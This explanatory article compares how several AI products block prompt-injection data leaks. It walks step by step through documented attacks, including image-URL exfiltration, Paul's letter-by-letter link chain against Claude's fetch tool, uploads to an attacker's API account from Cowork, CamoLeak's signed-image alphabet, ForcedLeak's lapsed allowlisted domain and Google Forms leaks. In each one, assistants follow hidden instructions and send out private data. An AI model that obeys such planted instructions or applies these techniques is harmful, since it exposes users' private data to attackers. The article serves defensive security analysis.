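Restricting request types doesn't solve this, because every image leak has used GET, the ordinary request for a page or image. The restriction is still useful because it stops an agent from posting a whole file in one request.

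OpenAI's own staff use Codex under tighter rules. OpenAI says its internal policy permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches may use only OpenAI's stored results. The published configuration automatically allows Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's own domains, a much shorter list than the one OpenAI offers customers. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists no network access as the default for developers who run Codex on their own computers, and Codex's search tool also uses stored results unless they change the setting.

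### Who gains from the mode

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on the judgement of an AI system that an attacker might also deceive. He infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's claim that most users don't need the mode is compatible with his inference if most users will never face such an attacker.

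*The Framing Gap* recorded no leaks in 48 trials of ordinary ChatGPT, but its test didn't cover the requests that Lockdown Mode blocks. The trials had ChatGPT summarise pages and counted a leak only if the secret appeared in its reply. The paper acknowledges that it used no connected accounts and that a reply may be the easiest channel to filter.

People whose secrets are both small and valuable have the most to gain from Lockdown Mode. The public-index check already makes stealing a long document slow, but a single page load could reveal whether an executive's mailbox mentions a planned takeover, and an attacker might well prepare indexed pages to find that out. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommends the mode to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

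Lockdown Mode helps people who combine private data with text from strangers, for example by having ChatGPT read both their email and the web. Someone who types in questions about their own medical results and has ChatGPT read no outside text gives an attacker no way to plant instructions. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* is therefore too broad in calling it worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT to give up outbound features.

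Those people also lose the most, because they often connected their data to use live research and agents that act across several accounts. Someone who mainly edits drafts and analyses uploaded spreadsheets would hardly notice the mode. A user who needs both the protection and live research could leave the mode on and switch it off for individual research chats. This is safe only if those chats contain nothing private, and ChatGPT's memory can bring details from earlier conversations into them.

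## Claude: fetching only addresses the model did not write

Anthropic lets Claude open a web address only if the address has appeared in the conversation somewhere other than in Claude's own writing. Google similarly checks where the links in Gemini's answers came from, while Anthropic's rule covers page fetches, the channel Tenable used against Gemini in 2025. Anthropic introduced the rule in September 2025, two years after it first had to stop Claude from leaking data through images.

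### A click before each image

By the summer of 2023 Claude accepted uploaded files, so an attacker could reach it through a document that a user wanted to discuss. Rehberger demonstrated this with a short biography of Albert Einstein. Instructions in the middle of the text told Claude to add an image whose address contained a 20-word summary of the user's earlier messages.

According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* (2023), Rehberger reported the flaw on 12 July and Anthropic closed the report on 26 July. As far as he could tell, Claude no longer loaded Markdown images until the user clicked "Show Image".

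This fix turned a zero-click leak into a one-click leak. Rehberger thought it imperfect and hoped for a better one. Its main weakness is that people click on images they expect to see. If Dana uploads a brochure and asks for a summary, a picture at the end looks natural, and clicking it sends out whatever its address contains. Users also have to click to see every harmless picture. But Anthropic didn't need a list of trusted image domains, so attackers had no listed domain to misuse. Rehberger misused one in an attack on Bard two months later.

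Anthropic fixed the image leak in Claude's iPhone app only in December 2024, 17 months after Rehberger's first report. The app had its own code for displaying answers, so the earlier fix didn't cover it. Willison lists the iPhone leak as a separate case.

Page fetches are easier to control in one place because Anthropic's servers make the request whichever app the user has open. But the rule is not the same in every Anthropic product that offers the fetch tool.

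### Which addresses Claude may fetch

Anthropic launched its web fetch tool, which retrieves the text of web pages and PDFs, on 10 September 2025 (*Release Notes*, 2025). It was at first a beta for developers who build software on Claude through its API. Willison (2025) found that switching on web search in the consumer Claude app also switched on this tool. In his test, the app would not open an address that Claude had put together itself.

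If hidden text on a page tells Claude to add the name of Dana's employer to an attacker's web address, the resulting address appears only in Claude's own output. The tool therefore returns an error, and the attacker's server receives nothing.

The protection depends heavily on which parts of the conversation count as sources of allowed addresses. The table gives the default settings in November 2026 for the API and for Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for developers on its own servers. The API column is based on Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the web fetch tool's documentation, and the Managed Agents column on Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

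| Where the address appears | API | Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| A user message | Counts | Counts |
| A web search result | Counts | Counts |
| A page that Claude fetched earlier | Counts | Counts |
| Output of a command-line tool | Counts if the developer's program runs the tool, but not if Anthropic runs it | Doesn't count |
| An outside service that Anthropic's servers connect to | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
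| The system prompt only | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Claude's own output only | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Managed Agents got this rule on 7 October 2026, more than a year after the API. Its version is stricter about tools and also ignores addresses inside attached documents. That is safer, but an agent can't open a source cited in an attached report unless the user copies the address into a message.

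To limit what an address can carry, the API's tool also rejects any address longer than 250 characters. It refuses an address that seems to contain a password or access key, unless the same password or key appears in the system prompt or the text of a user message. The check for passwords and keys is a backstop for when the main rule lets a bad address through. It recognises secrets by their appearance, so it wouldn't catch a home address or a diagnosis.

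### When the user's message contains other people's text

The rule treats everything in a user message as supplied by the user. This is usually true in the Claude app, where Dana types her own questions. But in software built on the API, the user message is whatever text the developer's program sends under that label, and Willison pointed out when the tool launched that many applications put untrusted text there.

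For example, an insurer might build a tool for handling customers' emails that joins a clerk's request ("summarise this") and the email into one user message. An address in the email then has the same status as one the clerk typed. The customer, or anyone posing as one, still can't make Claude attach private data to that address. But the email can list a ready-made address for every letter and digit, as Radware's email did against ChatGPT, and the tool will open each of them.

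Even in the Claude app, users may not see everything in the messages they send. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a link that filled in Claude's chat box with a question and with instructions hidden in invisible HTML tags. The user saw only the question, but pressing Enter sent both. An address hidden in that text would presumably count as written by the user. Oasis Security also notes that a default Claude session can reach the user's earlier conversations and stored memory, so the attack can work even if the user hasn't connected an email account.

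Tools that run on the developer's side are a bigger problem. Suppose the insurer also gives Claude a tool that runs commands on one of the insurer's computers. Like Google, Anthropic ignores addresses in the output of code that runs on its own servers, but by default it accepts any address that a developer's tool returns. Claude could therefore use the tool to print an address containing a customer's policy number, then fetch that address. Anthropic warns developers that even an error message can repeat text that Claude wrote.

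By November 2026 Anthropic had added a setting, `url_sources`, that lets developers switch off each type of source. For tool results, developers can also list either the only tools that count as sources or the tools that don't. Listing the tools that count is better for software that is still growing, because a tool added later won't count unless someone adds it to the list, whereas with a list of exceptions every new tool counts by default.

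The setting for user messages is only on or off, so turning it off to block links in the pasted email would also block links the clerk types. The insurer would do better to pass the email to Claude as a tool result and exclude that tool. Claude could then open links the clerk types but not links in the email. These settings matter little, though, if the insurer also runs Claude's commands on a machine with its own internet connection, because a command can contact the attacker directly.

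### The optional list of domains

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* refers to a "residual risk" even with the address rule, and recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers who worry about leaks can disable the tool, limit the number of fetches with the `max_uses` setting, or restrict fetches to domains they list in `allowed_domains`. The number of fetches is unlimited by default.

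Willison considers `allowed_domains` a much stronger protection than the address rule, provided that nobody can use any listed domain to collect data. He calls choosing such domains "a tricky proposition". According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, each entry also covers all of the domain's subdomains. If a developer lists the domain of a hosting company that gives each customer a subdomain, Claude can fetch pages from any customer's site, including an attacker's. Developers can narrow an entry to one part of a site, such as its blog. Anthropic also advises them to use plain ASCII characters in their lists, because a domain written with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to a well-known one but belong to somebody else.

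Since 20 October 2026, administrators can turn web fetch off for their whole organisation or set the domains for everyone. In Managed Agents, an address must pass both the organisation's list and the agent's own. Any address a redirect leads to must pass both lists too, so an open redirect on a listed domain no longer helps an attacker.

### Paul's coffee shop

Under the original rule, which Anthropic had documented from the start, Claude could open any link it found on a page it had already fetched. Claude didn't write those links, but an attacker who owned the page could have.

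Ayush Paul used this against the Claude app in July 2026. dyb's *The Read-Only Lie* dates Paul's account, *The Memory Heist*, to 9 July. Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. When Claude opened the site, it received a message that the site's abuse protection required AI assistants to identify their users. According to the message, the limits of Claude's fetch tool meant that Claude would have to find the user's profile one letter at a time, using a link provided for each letter. Claude followed a series of these links, each leading to more links. According to Willison (2026), Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way.

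The method is easier to follow with Dana's four-digit door code, 4471. The site's first page has ten links, one for each digit. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Claude opens `coffee-shop/4`, because the code starts with 4. The attacker's server now knows the first digit.
2. The server answers with a page containing ten new links, from `coffee-shop/40` to `coffee-shop/49`. Claude opens `coffee-shop/44`.
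3. The next page has links from `coffee-shop/440` to `coffee-shop/449`, and Claude opens `coffee-shop/447`.
4. Claude opens `coffee-shop/4471`, and the attacker reads the whole code in the server's log.

Claude only chooses from the links it is shown and never writes an address itself, so the address rule permits each choice. An attacker who lists addresses in an email has to prepare them all in advance, but Paul's server could write each set of links after seeing Claude's last choice. For six-letter names there are about 309 million possible pages (26⁶), and the server needs to write only the six that Claude opens. Because each address extends the previous one, the letters also stay in order, whereas Radware's researchers had to arrange the order separately in their attack on ChatGPT.

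Names, cities and employers are short, so leaking one letter per request is fast enough to reveal them. A limit on fetches would have helped a little. If a developer had allowed five fetches, the first would have opened the home page and the other four would have leaked four letters, or eight if each page had contained a link for every pair of letters (26 × 26 = 676 links).

The private data came from Claude's memory of earlier conversations, so the user didn't have to upload anything or connect an account. The attack only required the user to prompt Claude to open the site, perhaps by asking about a coffee shop. The site showed its false notice only when a request was labeled as coming from Claude's fetch tool, so anyone who checked the address in an ordinary browser would have seen nothing odd.

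### What Anthropic changed, and where

Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It then stopped the fetch tool from following links in pages it had fetched. A site can no longer lead Claude from page to page, so the coffee shop would now learn at most that Claude opened its home page.

This fix makes Claude much worse at browsing. If Dana gives Claude the address of a software manual's contents page, Claude can read the list of chapters but can't open any of them. It also can't follow links to the second page of a long article, a source in a footnote or a product in a catalogue. Dana has to paste in each address, or Claude has to find the page through a web search, which works only if the search engine lists it. Search engines often don't list new or obscure pages.

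Claude can still fetch addresses that appear in search results, so a slow leak remains possible in principle. An attacker could get a page listed for each letter of the alphabet and have Claude search for the pages one after another. This takes more preparation than Paul's site did and depends on what the search engine returns.

OpenAI's public-index check would have stopped the coffee shop attack while inconveniencing users less. A crawler is unlikely to have recorded pages that Paul's server generated on demand, but it has probably recorded most manuals and news articles, so ChatGPT can still follow links to those.

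Anthropic seems to have made the change only in the Claude app. In November 2026 the API still accepted links from fetched pages by default, and the rule that Managed Agents received in October, three months after Paul's disclosure, explicitly allows them. Anthropic may have kept them because a research agent that can't follow links is of little use. But a developer who builds an agent with access to customer records and keeps the defaults would be exposed to the kind of attack Anthropic stopped in its own app. Developers can prevent this by using `url_sources` to exclude fetched pages, but their agents then lose the same browsing that Claude's users lost.

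dyb argues that Anthropic closed the particular channel and left the underlying condition in place, since any request that an attacker can observe carries information. That is true, but the size of the channel matters too. In the app, the rule now limits attackers to addresses that the user or a search engine supplied, which makes stealing even a name laborious.

### Uploads through Anthropic's own API

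The address rule applies to only one tool. When Claude writes and runs a program, the program makes its own requests and can build any address. Anthropic therefore limits where Claude Cowork, its agent for working with a user's files, can send web traffic. By default, Cowork can reach only an allowlist of domains.

In January 2026 PromptArmor got files out without leaving that list. The list included the domain of Anthropic's API, and the API lets customers store files in their accounts. Willison summarises the attack, which works like this:

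1. The attacker opens an ordinary Anthropic account and obtains an API key, a string of characters that tells the service which account a request belongs to.
2. The attacker puts the key in instructions hidden in something Cowork will read.
3. Cowork follows the instructions and uploads the files it can see to Anthropic's API, using the attacker's key.
4. Cowork's network rules let the upload through, because the domain is on the list.
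5. Anthropic's API stores the files in the attacker's account, and the attacker downloads them later.

Rehberger had reported the same route in October 2025. Like his use of Apps Script against Bard and of Microsoft's cloud storage against ChatGPT, it worked because a domain identifies who runs the server, not which customer receives the data. Those two attacks had to fit the data into a web address, but Cowork's upload could carry whole files, so a single request could leak data too long to spell out through Paul's coffee shop.

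Removing the API from the list would close the route, but it would also break any program in Cowork that legitimately calls Claude. A narrower fix would check the key as well as the domain, and allow an upload only if the key belongs to the user or their organisation. Anthropic's fetch tool already does something similar by refusing addresses that contain a key the user didn't supply. For Cowork, the check would have to sit outside the sandbox, because injected instructions could tamper with anything inside it.

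On 5 November 2026 Anthropic began letting organisations restrict the network addresses from which their own API keys work. This makes a stolen key less useful, but it wouldn't stop the Cowork attack, because the key in that attack belongs to the attacker, who can leave the restriction off.

Developers who use Managed Agents can set a list of permitted hosts for the sandbox where an agent's programs run. Until 7 October 2026 that list didn't apply to web search and web fetch, so an agent could still open pages on sites that its programs couldn't contact. The list now applies to those tools too, so a developer who wants Claude to read a supplier's website must add the site to the list, which also lets the agent's programs contact it. Programs are the greater risk because they can build any address and may be able to upload files. Developers can restrict the fetch tool to fewer sites than the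 sandbox, but not the reverse.

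## GitHub Copilot Chat and GitLab Duo: restricting images to the vendor's own servers

Programmers store code and work on it together on GitHub and GitLab. Each site has an assistant that can read the code, called GitHub Copilot Chat and GitLab Duo respectively. One account often has access to both public projects, where any stranger can post, and private ones. The assistant has the same permissions as the person using it, so text in a public project can instruct it to read private code. After researchers showed this, both companies restricted which servers images in an answer can come from, and GitHub later stopped showing images in Copilot Chat at all.

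### The 2024 fix

Rehberger found the image flaw in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. He put instructions in a source file comment. When a user asked Copilot to explain the file, its answer began with an image whose address contained codes and names from earlier in the conversation, and the editor requested the image. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, he reported this on 25 February 2024. GitHub replied on 6 March that it was already tracking the problem, and confirmed a fix on 12 June.

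Accounts of the fix differ slightly. Rehberger thought the extension no longer displayed Markdown images at all, while Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, wrote that it blocked images from untrusted domains. Vulners' *GitHub*, an undated summary in a vulnerability database, also mentions trusted domains and says GitHub added a dialog warning users about links. Rehberger's test image was on his own server, so either rule would have blocked it.

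The extension's agent mode could also leak data by opening web pages, and it asked for confirmation only if the site was not on a list of trusted domains. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reports that the code searched the address for a trusted domain's name without working out which part was the domain. An attacker could therefore pass the check by putting `.github.com` later in another site's address. In a test, Copilot read a GitHub access token from a local file and sent it out this way. The VS Code team stopped using the list for page fetches and made the tool ask before opening any address it hadn't seen before.

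### GitHub's image proxy

GitHub's website has a Content Security Policy that lets the browser load images only from domains GitHub owns. But a project's README, the page that introduces it, often includes images from other sites. GitHub displays these through Camo, a proxy server that fetches them on the browser's behalf. According to GitHub's *camo*, the proxy was originally meant to prevent the warnings that browsers show when a secure page loads an image over an insecure connection. GitHub says it also hides details of the reader's browser from whoever hosts the image.

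Camo works as follows:

1. Someone posts Markdown that contains an outside image. GitHub replaces the image's address with one on `camo.githubusercontent.com`.
2. GitHub adds a signature to the new address, which is a code computed from the original address with a secret key.
3. A reader's browser requests the Camo address, which the policy allows.
4. Camo checks the signature. If it is valid, Camo fetches the picture from the original site and passes it on. Otherwise Camo refuses.

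If Camo didn't require signatures, anyone could ask it to fetch any address, and an attacker could use it as a relay, like the Teams service in EchoLeak. The signatures stop Copilot from adding Dana's door code to the attacker's address, because the changed address would no longer match its signature and Copilot doesn't have the key to compute a new one.

### CamoLeak

In June 2025 Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found a way to leak data without changing any signed address. He reported it to GitHub and described it in *CamoLeak*, published on 8 October.

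Mayraz hid his instructions in the description of a pull request, a proposed code change that other people review, using GitHub's official feature for invisible comments. The notification GitHub sent to the project's owner didn't show the hidden text either. When a different user asked Copilot about the page, it followed the instructions. Mayraz could make it read that user's private repositories and put the contents in a link, but the user still had to click it.

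To steal data without a click, Mayraz needed Copilot to display an image, which required an address signed by GitHub. GitHub signs image addresses for anyone, because anyone can post a README. Its API converts Markdown on request and returns the signed addresses. Mayraz obtained a signed address for each letter and symbol he might need, all pointing to his own server. In the hidden comment, he listed these addresses and told Copilot to draw the secret as a picture made of the images. His server answered each request with a transparent one-pixel image, so the user saw nothing unusual.

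Suppose the secret is Dana's door code, 4471. Copilot writes four images, one for each digit. The first two have the same address, so the browser might request it once and reuse the picture, and the attacker would see only 4, 7 and 1. Mayraz avoided this by having Copilot add a new random number to the end of each Camo address. Camo accepted these addresses, so its signature evidently didn't cover the added number. Presumably Camo didn't pass the number on to his server either, or he could have put the secret there and not needed the alphabet.

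He used this method to leak the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project. He also had Copilot search all of a victim's code for Amazon cloud keys and send out what it found. Leaking a 40-character key takes 40 images, one for each character.

Most reports use Mayraz's own severity score of 9.6 out of 10. Some write-ups also wrongly identify the flaw as CVE-2025-59145. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-59145* describes malware that an attacker added to the JavaScript package color-name in September 2025.

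### Why GitHub removed images

GitHub fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025. Legit Security reports that GitHub disabled images in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that GitHub told Mayraz it no longer allowed anyone to use Camo to leak sensitive user information. Both accounts can be true, since a chat that shows no images can't send requests through Camo.

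Repairing Camo itself would have been difficult. Camo's signature shows that GitHub processed an address, but not who asked for it or why. According to the project's documentation, GitHub signs addresses so that it can clear cached images and ban or slow down abusers. Refusing to sign suspicious images wouldn't have helped, because an attacker can use any set of ordinary pictures on one server to represent the alphabet.

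A limit on the number of images would only have slowed the leak, as with ChatGPT. A provenance check like Google's would have rejected the addresses with random numbers added, since those addresses weren't in the comment. But the attacker could have gotten around this check by preparing several addresses for each letter, as Radware did against ChatGPT.

GitHub could also have blocked Camo in the chat and still shown images stored on GitHub itself. An attacker can't read GitHub's server logs, so these images would leak nothing unless some GitHub feature revealed requests for them to outsiders. By showing no images, GitHub avoids having to check for such a feature now and again each time it adds a feature.

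Removing images doesn't block Mayraz's original one-click link. If the warning dialog that Vulners mentions applies there, the user can stop the leak, but they may not recognize the data in the address because it is encoded, as in ShadowLeak. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) lists another information-disclosure flaw in Copilot Chat, with a score of 6.5 and an official fix. It requires some action by the user, which could be clicking a link, but many other flaws also require user action.

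### GitLab Duo and the streamed answer

GitLab learned in March 2024 that Duo could leak data through links. The researcher joaxcar (2024) showed in *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* that a stranger's comment on a public issue (an entry in a project's bug tracker) could make Duo present a harmless-looking link containing text from a private issue. The injections worked about one time in three, and the text leaked only if the victim clicked the link. joaxcar suggested not displaying links with hidden addresses, allowing only links to listed domains, or warning users before they left the site.

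Legit Security demonstrated an attack on GitLab Duo that needed no click. Its *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, reports that Duo followed instructions hidden in source code, comments, commit messages and descriptions. The researchers concealed the text by encoding it or by writing it in white with GitLab's feature for mathematical formulas.

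In the main demonstration, the researchers hid instructions in a file in a public project. The victim asked Duo an ordinary question about the file. Duo can look up any merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) that the user has access to, even if it isn't open on the screen. Following the hidden instructions, Duo read one from the victim's private project, encoded the code changes and put them in an image's address.

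To make the browser load that image, the researchers used a weakness like the one in SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed more than a year later. Duo's page converted each part of an answer to HTML as it arrived, but whether a tag should be rendered or shown as text depends on what surrounds it. A tag inside a code block, for example, should be shown as text. If the tag arrives before the page has detected the block, the page treats it as a real tag and the browser requests the image.

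An unfinished code block is safer because the software treats the end of the text received so far as the end of the block and displays everything inside as text. GitLab noted this when its developers built Duo's display code. The danger was HTML outside a block, and the researchers found they could place it in the visible label of a link.

Duo also passed its answers through DOMPurify, a widely used sanitizer. But DOMPurify mainly stops attackers from running scripts on a page, and by default it keeps images, forms and links. An image tag without a script can therefore get through, and that is enough to leak data. The flaw arose because the page rendered HTML too early and the sanitizer had no rule about where an image could point.

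GitLab's developers had already encountered stray HTML in Duo's answers, but only as a cosmetic problem. An issue in GitLab's tracker, *Duo Chat*, describes HTML breaking the page layout and proposes showing the tags as text. That change would have blocked the raw image tag but not joaxcar's Markdown link.

### Links and images to trusted addresses only

Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025. GitLab's fix checks the address of every link in the HTML, instead of in the model's Markdown, before the page displays it. The merge request for the fix includes test prompts for Markdown links, HTML links and plain addresses, inside and outside code blocks and with some characters escaped. One of these prompts closely follows joaxcar's demonstration, so the fix probably addressed that report too, nearly 13 months after GitLab received it.

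As GitLab (2025) describes the rule in the release of 7 April, Duo leaves an address alone if it is on one of these domains:

- `docs.gitlab.com`, which hosts GitLab's manual
- the domain of the GitLab site in use, which matters because many organisations run GitLab on their own servers
- `gitlab.com`, which GitLab planned to remove from the list once other code could supply the site's own domain

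Legit Security says the fix also stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside domains. GitLab told the researchers that it had fixed the prompt injection as well as the HTML flaw, but it can only have made injection harder, because the defences it describes are probabilistic. They separate untrusted text from the rest of the prompt and screen for attacks.

Whether this rule prevents leaks depends on what runs on the trusted domains, as it did with Google's rule when Bard sent data to Apps Script. GitLab's *Proxying assets* explains that administrators can set up their own Camo server for outside images. If an administrator put that server at an address Duo trusts, the CamoLeak method would in principle work on GitLab too. Anyone able to post on the site could collect signed addresses and list them in a hidden comment. Administrators can avoid this by giving the proxy a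 separate domain.

### What a developer loses

The table applies the two rules to things a developer might want in an answer.

| Item | Copilot Chat on GitHub's website | GitLab Duo Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture diagram stored in the project | Blocked | Allowed |
| Screenshot uploaded to a bug report | Blocked | Allowed |
| Build badge (a small image showing whether the tests pass) from the site's own testing service | Blocked | Allowed |
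| Build badge from an outside testing service | Blocked | Blocked |
| Link to a software library's own website | Allowed, probably with a warning | Blocked |

GitHub's ban on images is a minor inconvenience for developers. Copilot can still link to the pages where diagrams and screenshots appear, and it can replace a badge with a sentence such as "the tests are failing". The ban matters most when the question is about the picture itself, for example when a developer asks which of several bug reports shows a particular broken screen. Duo can still show those screenshots if people uploaded them to GitLab.

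GitLab's restriction on links probably inconveniences users more than GitHub's ban on images. Programmers often need documentation from other sites, and Duo can't give them a working link to it, so they have to search for the page themselves. But the restriction stops data from leaking when a user clicks a malicious link, whereas GitHub relies on users to judge which links are safe. GitHub's ban on images protects better against a forgotten service on a trusted domain, a risk GitLab still has to watch for.

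Neither rule covers data that the assistant posts on the site itself. A report to GitLab describes an invisible comment that tells Duo to include the titles of linked issues when it reviews a merge request. If the merge request is public and some of those issues are private, the attacker can read the private titles in the review, without any image or outside link.

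## Salesforce, Superhuman and Slack: lists of trusted domains

Sales, email and messaging software must show links and images from many outside sites, because businesses keep their documents, forms and manuals in other companies' products. GitLab could limit Duo's links to its own manual and the customer's own site. Salesforce and Superhuman, an email application, let the browser load images from a longer list of domains, and researchers found a domain on each list that they could use to collect data. Slack's assistant would write a link to an attacker's site, and messaging apps like Slack often open links before anyone clicks them.

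### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, a database of a company's customers, deals and leads (people who might buy something). Its Agentforce AI agents read those records, draft messages and carry out tasks. Many companies collect some of their leads through Web-to-Lead, which puts a form on a public website and stores each submission as a new lead. Anyone who fills in the form is writing text that Agentforce may later read.

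In July 2025 the security company Noma Security found a way, which it called ForcedLeak, to steal CRM data through that form. According to Noma's account, reposted by the forum user Nytro as *ForcedLeak* (2025), most fields on the form allow only 40 or 80 characters, but the description field allows 42,000, which is plenty of room for instructions. Noma had first asked Agentforce which colour red and yellow make, and it answered, so it did not seem to be restricted to sales questions.

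The attack had these steps:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description field.
2. An employee asks Agentforce to look up the new lead, answer its questions and draft a reply.
3. Agentforce reads the description and follows the instructions, which tell it to collect the email addresses of the company's leads.
4. It ends its answer with an image whose address contains those email addresses.
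5. The employee's browser requests the image, and the attacker's server logs the request.

The last step should have failed, because Salesforce had a Content Security Policy that limited where images could come from. Noma published the list of allowed domains, which has 22 entries, 15 of them with wildcards that cover every subdomain. The registration for one of them, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had lapsed, so Noma bought it for $5 and pointed it at its own server. Browsers enforce the policy by comparing domain names, without checking who owns them.

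Noma may not have needed to buy the lapsed domain, because the list also included every subdomain of `amazonaws.com`, where Amazon gives its cloud customers addresses for their storage and servers. An attacker could probably have rented storage there and read its request log, much as Rehberger did with Microsoft's `windows.net` against ChatGPT. Recovering the lapsed domain does not address this risk.

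### What Salesforce changed

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce took back the lapsed domain. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), it also released patches that stop Agentforce and Einstein, its other generative AI, from sending output to untrusted addresses.

Salesforce built the restriction on an existing feature called Trusted URLs. *Manage Trusted URLs*, from an older edition of Salesforce's documentation, describes the feature as a list of outside sites from which Salesforce pages may load content. An administrator enters a domain, with a wildcard if needed, and selects the kinds of content it may supply, such as images, fonts, scripts or framed pages. Salesforce adds these choices to the Content Security Policy that it sends to the browser.

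Salesforce now also applies the list to the text of an agent's answers. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that, when Agentforce Chat displays an answer in the Salesforce web app, it replaces any address not marked as trusted with the placeholder "URL_REDACTED". This covers Markdown links and images, as well as addresses inside HTML and CSS, the page-styling language, which can load a background image without an image tag. The redaction also stops an attacker from drawing a fake login screen over the chat if the screen has to load content from the attacker's server.

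Redaction covers links, which an image policy doesn't restrict. It may also protect customers from mistakes in Salesforce's own list. Salesforce adds some domains to every customer's policy to make its products work together, and these don't appear among the customer's trusted URLs. The lapsed domain was apparently one of them. If redaction allows only the customer's trusted URLs and own Salesforce addresses, it would remove an image from another lapsed Salesforce domain before the browser could request it.

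### What administrators have to maintain

TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that the rule took effect on 8 September 2025. Administrators had to approve every outside domain their agents used, including those for feedback forms, knowledge bases, image hosts and other companies' documentation, or the links would stop working. They could approve domains in Trusted URLs or in an agent's instructions. Changing the list takes two powerful permissions, one of which lets a person modify all the organisation's data, so a salesperson who finds a link missing has to ask someone who holds both.

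An entry applies to the whole organisation, so a domain that an administrator adds for an agent can also supply content to ordinary Salesforce pages. A less obvious risk is that an administrator may have added a domain years ago so that a dashboard could show a chart, and agents can presumably now put links to that domain in their answers.

Salesforce turns on the image permission by default for each new entry. Unless an administrator unticks the box, an entry meant only to let agents link to a supplier's manual will also let them display images from the supplier's domain. PromptArmor advises allowing images only where agents need them, and avoiding wildcards that cover sites where strangers can post.

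PromptArmor also recommends data masking, which replaces names, email addresses, card numbers and similar details with placeholders before the model receives them. With masking on, the model in ForcedLeak would have had no real email addresses to copy into the image. Masking would fail, though, if Salesforce put the real values back before the browser displayed the answer. Another Salesforce setting, still in beta, detects injections, but Salesforce appears to train AI on the data of customers who turn it on.

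None of this restricts an agent's tools. In April 2026 Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak, another attack that began with a public lead form. According to Claw Times, the agent looked up CRM records and emailed them to an outside address, with no limit on the amount of data. The attack used no web address, so redaction had nothing to remove. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) classifies the findings as an incident with actual harm, although the leak seems to have been the researchers' own test. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario and that agents now ask for confirmation by default before email actions. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, it had already added confirmation in August 2025 for other actions, such as changing a customer's contact details or resetting a password.

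Some of Salesforce's guidance could reopen the image route for leaking data. Agentforce Coworker, an assistant that can draw on sources such as Google Drive, redacts addresses by default. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to add each connected source to the list of trusted URLs, and gives `docs.google.com` as the example. Superhuman's list included the same domain, and researchers used it to steal email.

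### A form on Google's domain

Superhuman's assistant searches the user's mailbox. In December 2025 PromptArmor sent a test mailbox an email with hidden instructions, then asked the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that the assistant sent out the full contents of several other emails, including legal and medical ones. In another test, a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The user did not have to open the malicious email.

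Superhuman's Content Security Policy would have blocked an image from PromptArmor's own server, but it allowed `docs.google.com`, which hosts Google Forms. A form's creator can make a link with the answers already filled in, and one kind of link submits those answers as soon as it is opened. Suppose an attacker creates a form with one question. The hidden instructions have Dana's assistant insert an image whose address is one of these self-submitting links, with her door code, 4471, as the answer. Her browser requests the image from Google, which the policy permits, and Google records 4471 as a response that the attacker can read, even though no picture comes back.

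Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identifies the policy's entry for `docs.google.com` as the root cause. Google runs the domain well, but anyone with a free account can create a form there and receive the data sent to it. The same risk applies to any domain where strangers can host forms, files or programs, if the host gives them any information about the requests they receive. Even a download counter would be enough, because an attacker could upload ten pictures, one for each digit, and learn a digit from which count went up.

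A policy entry can name a path as well as a domain, so Superhuman could in principle have allowed Google documents but not forms. This protection is limited because browsers ignore the path after a redirect, and because it depends on somebody knowing every feature Google offers on the domain.

Removing the entry would not have stopped all leaks, because Superhuman's assistants could leak data in other ways. Its mail assistant could fetch any web address while searching for an answer. Superhuman Go, a separate assistant that reads the page in the user's browser and connects to services such as Gmail, displayed images from an attacker's own domain. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user asked Go for help with bad reviews on a website, and instructions on that website made Go leak financial figures from an email.

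PromptArmor reported the first flaws on a Friday night, 5 December. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features the following Monday and began deploying repairs on Tuesday. Further fixes followed until 11 January 2026, the day before publication. Users temporarily lost some functions, but their mail did not stay exposed while engineers worked on the repairs.

The Google Forms route soon appeared in OpenAI's Codex too. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes how Codex, asked to sort a user's email, sent messages to an attacker's form through an image. PromptArmor reported this to OpenAI on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

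Glean, which makes a workplace assistant, combines a list of trusted domains with a check on where each address came from. According to Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring*, the assistant can keep an address if a trusted tool returned it, if the user supplied it, or if it is on a trusted domain. The last condition has the same weakness as Superhuman's list, because if the administrator lists `docs.google.com`, a Google Forms address that the model made up would pass.

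### Slack AI

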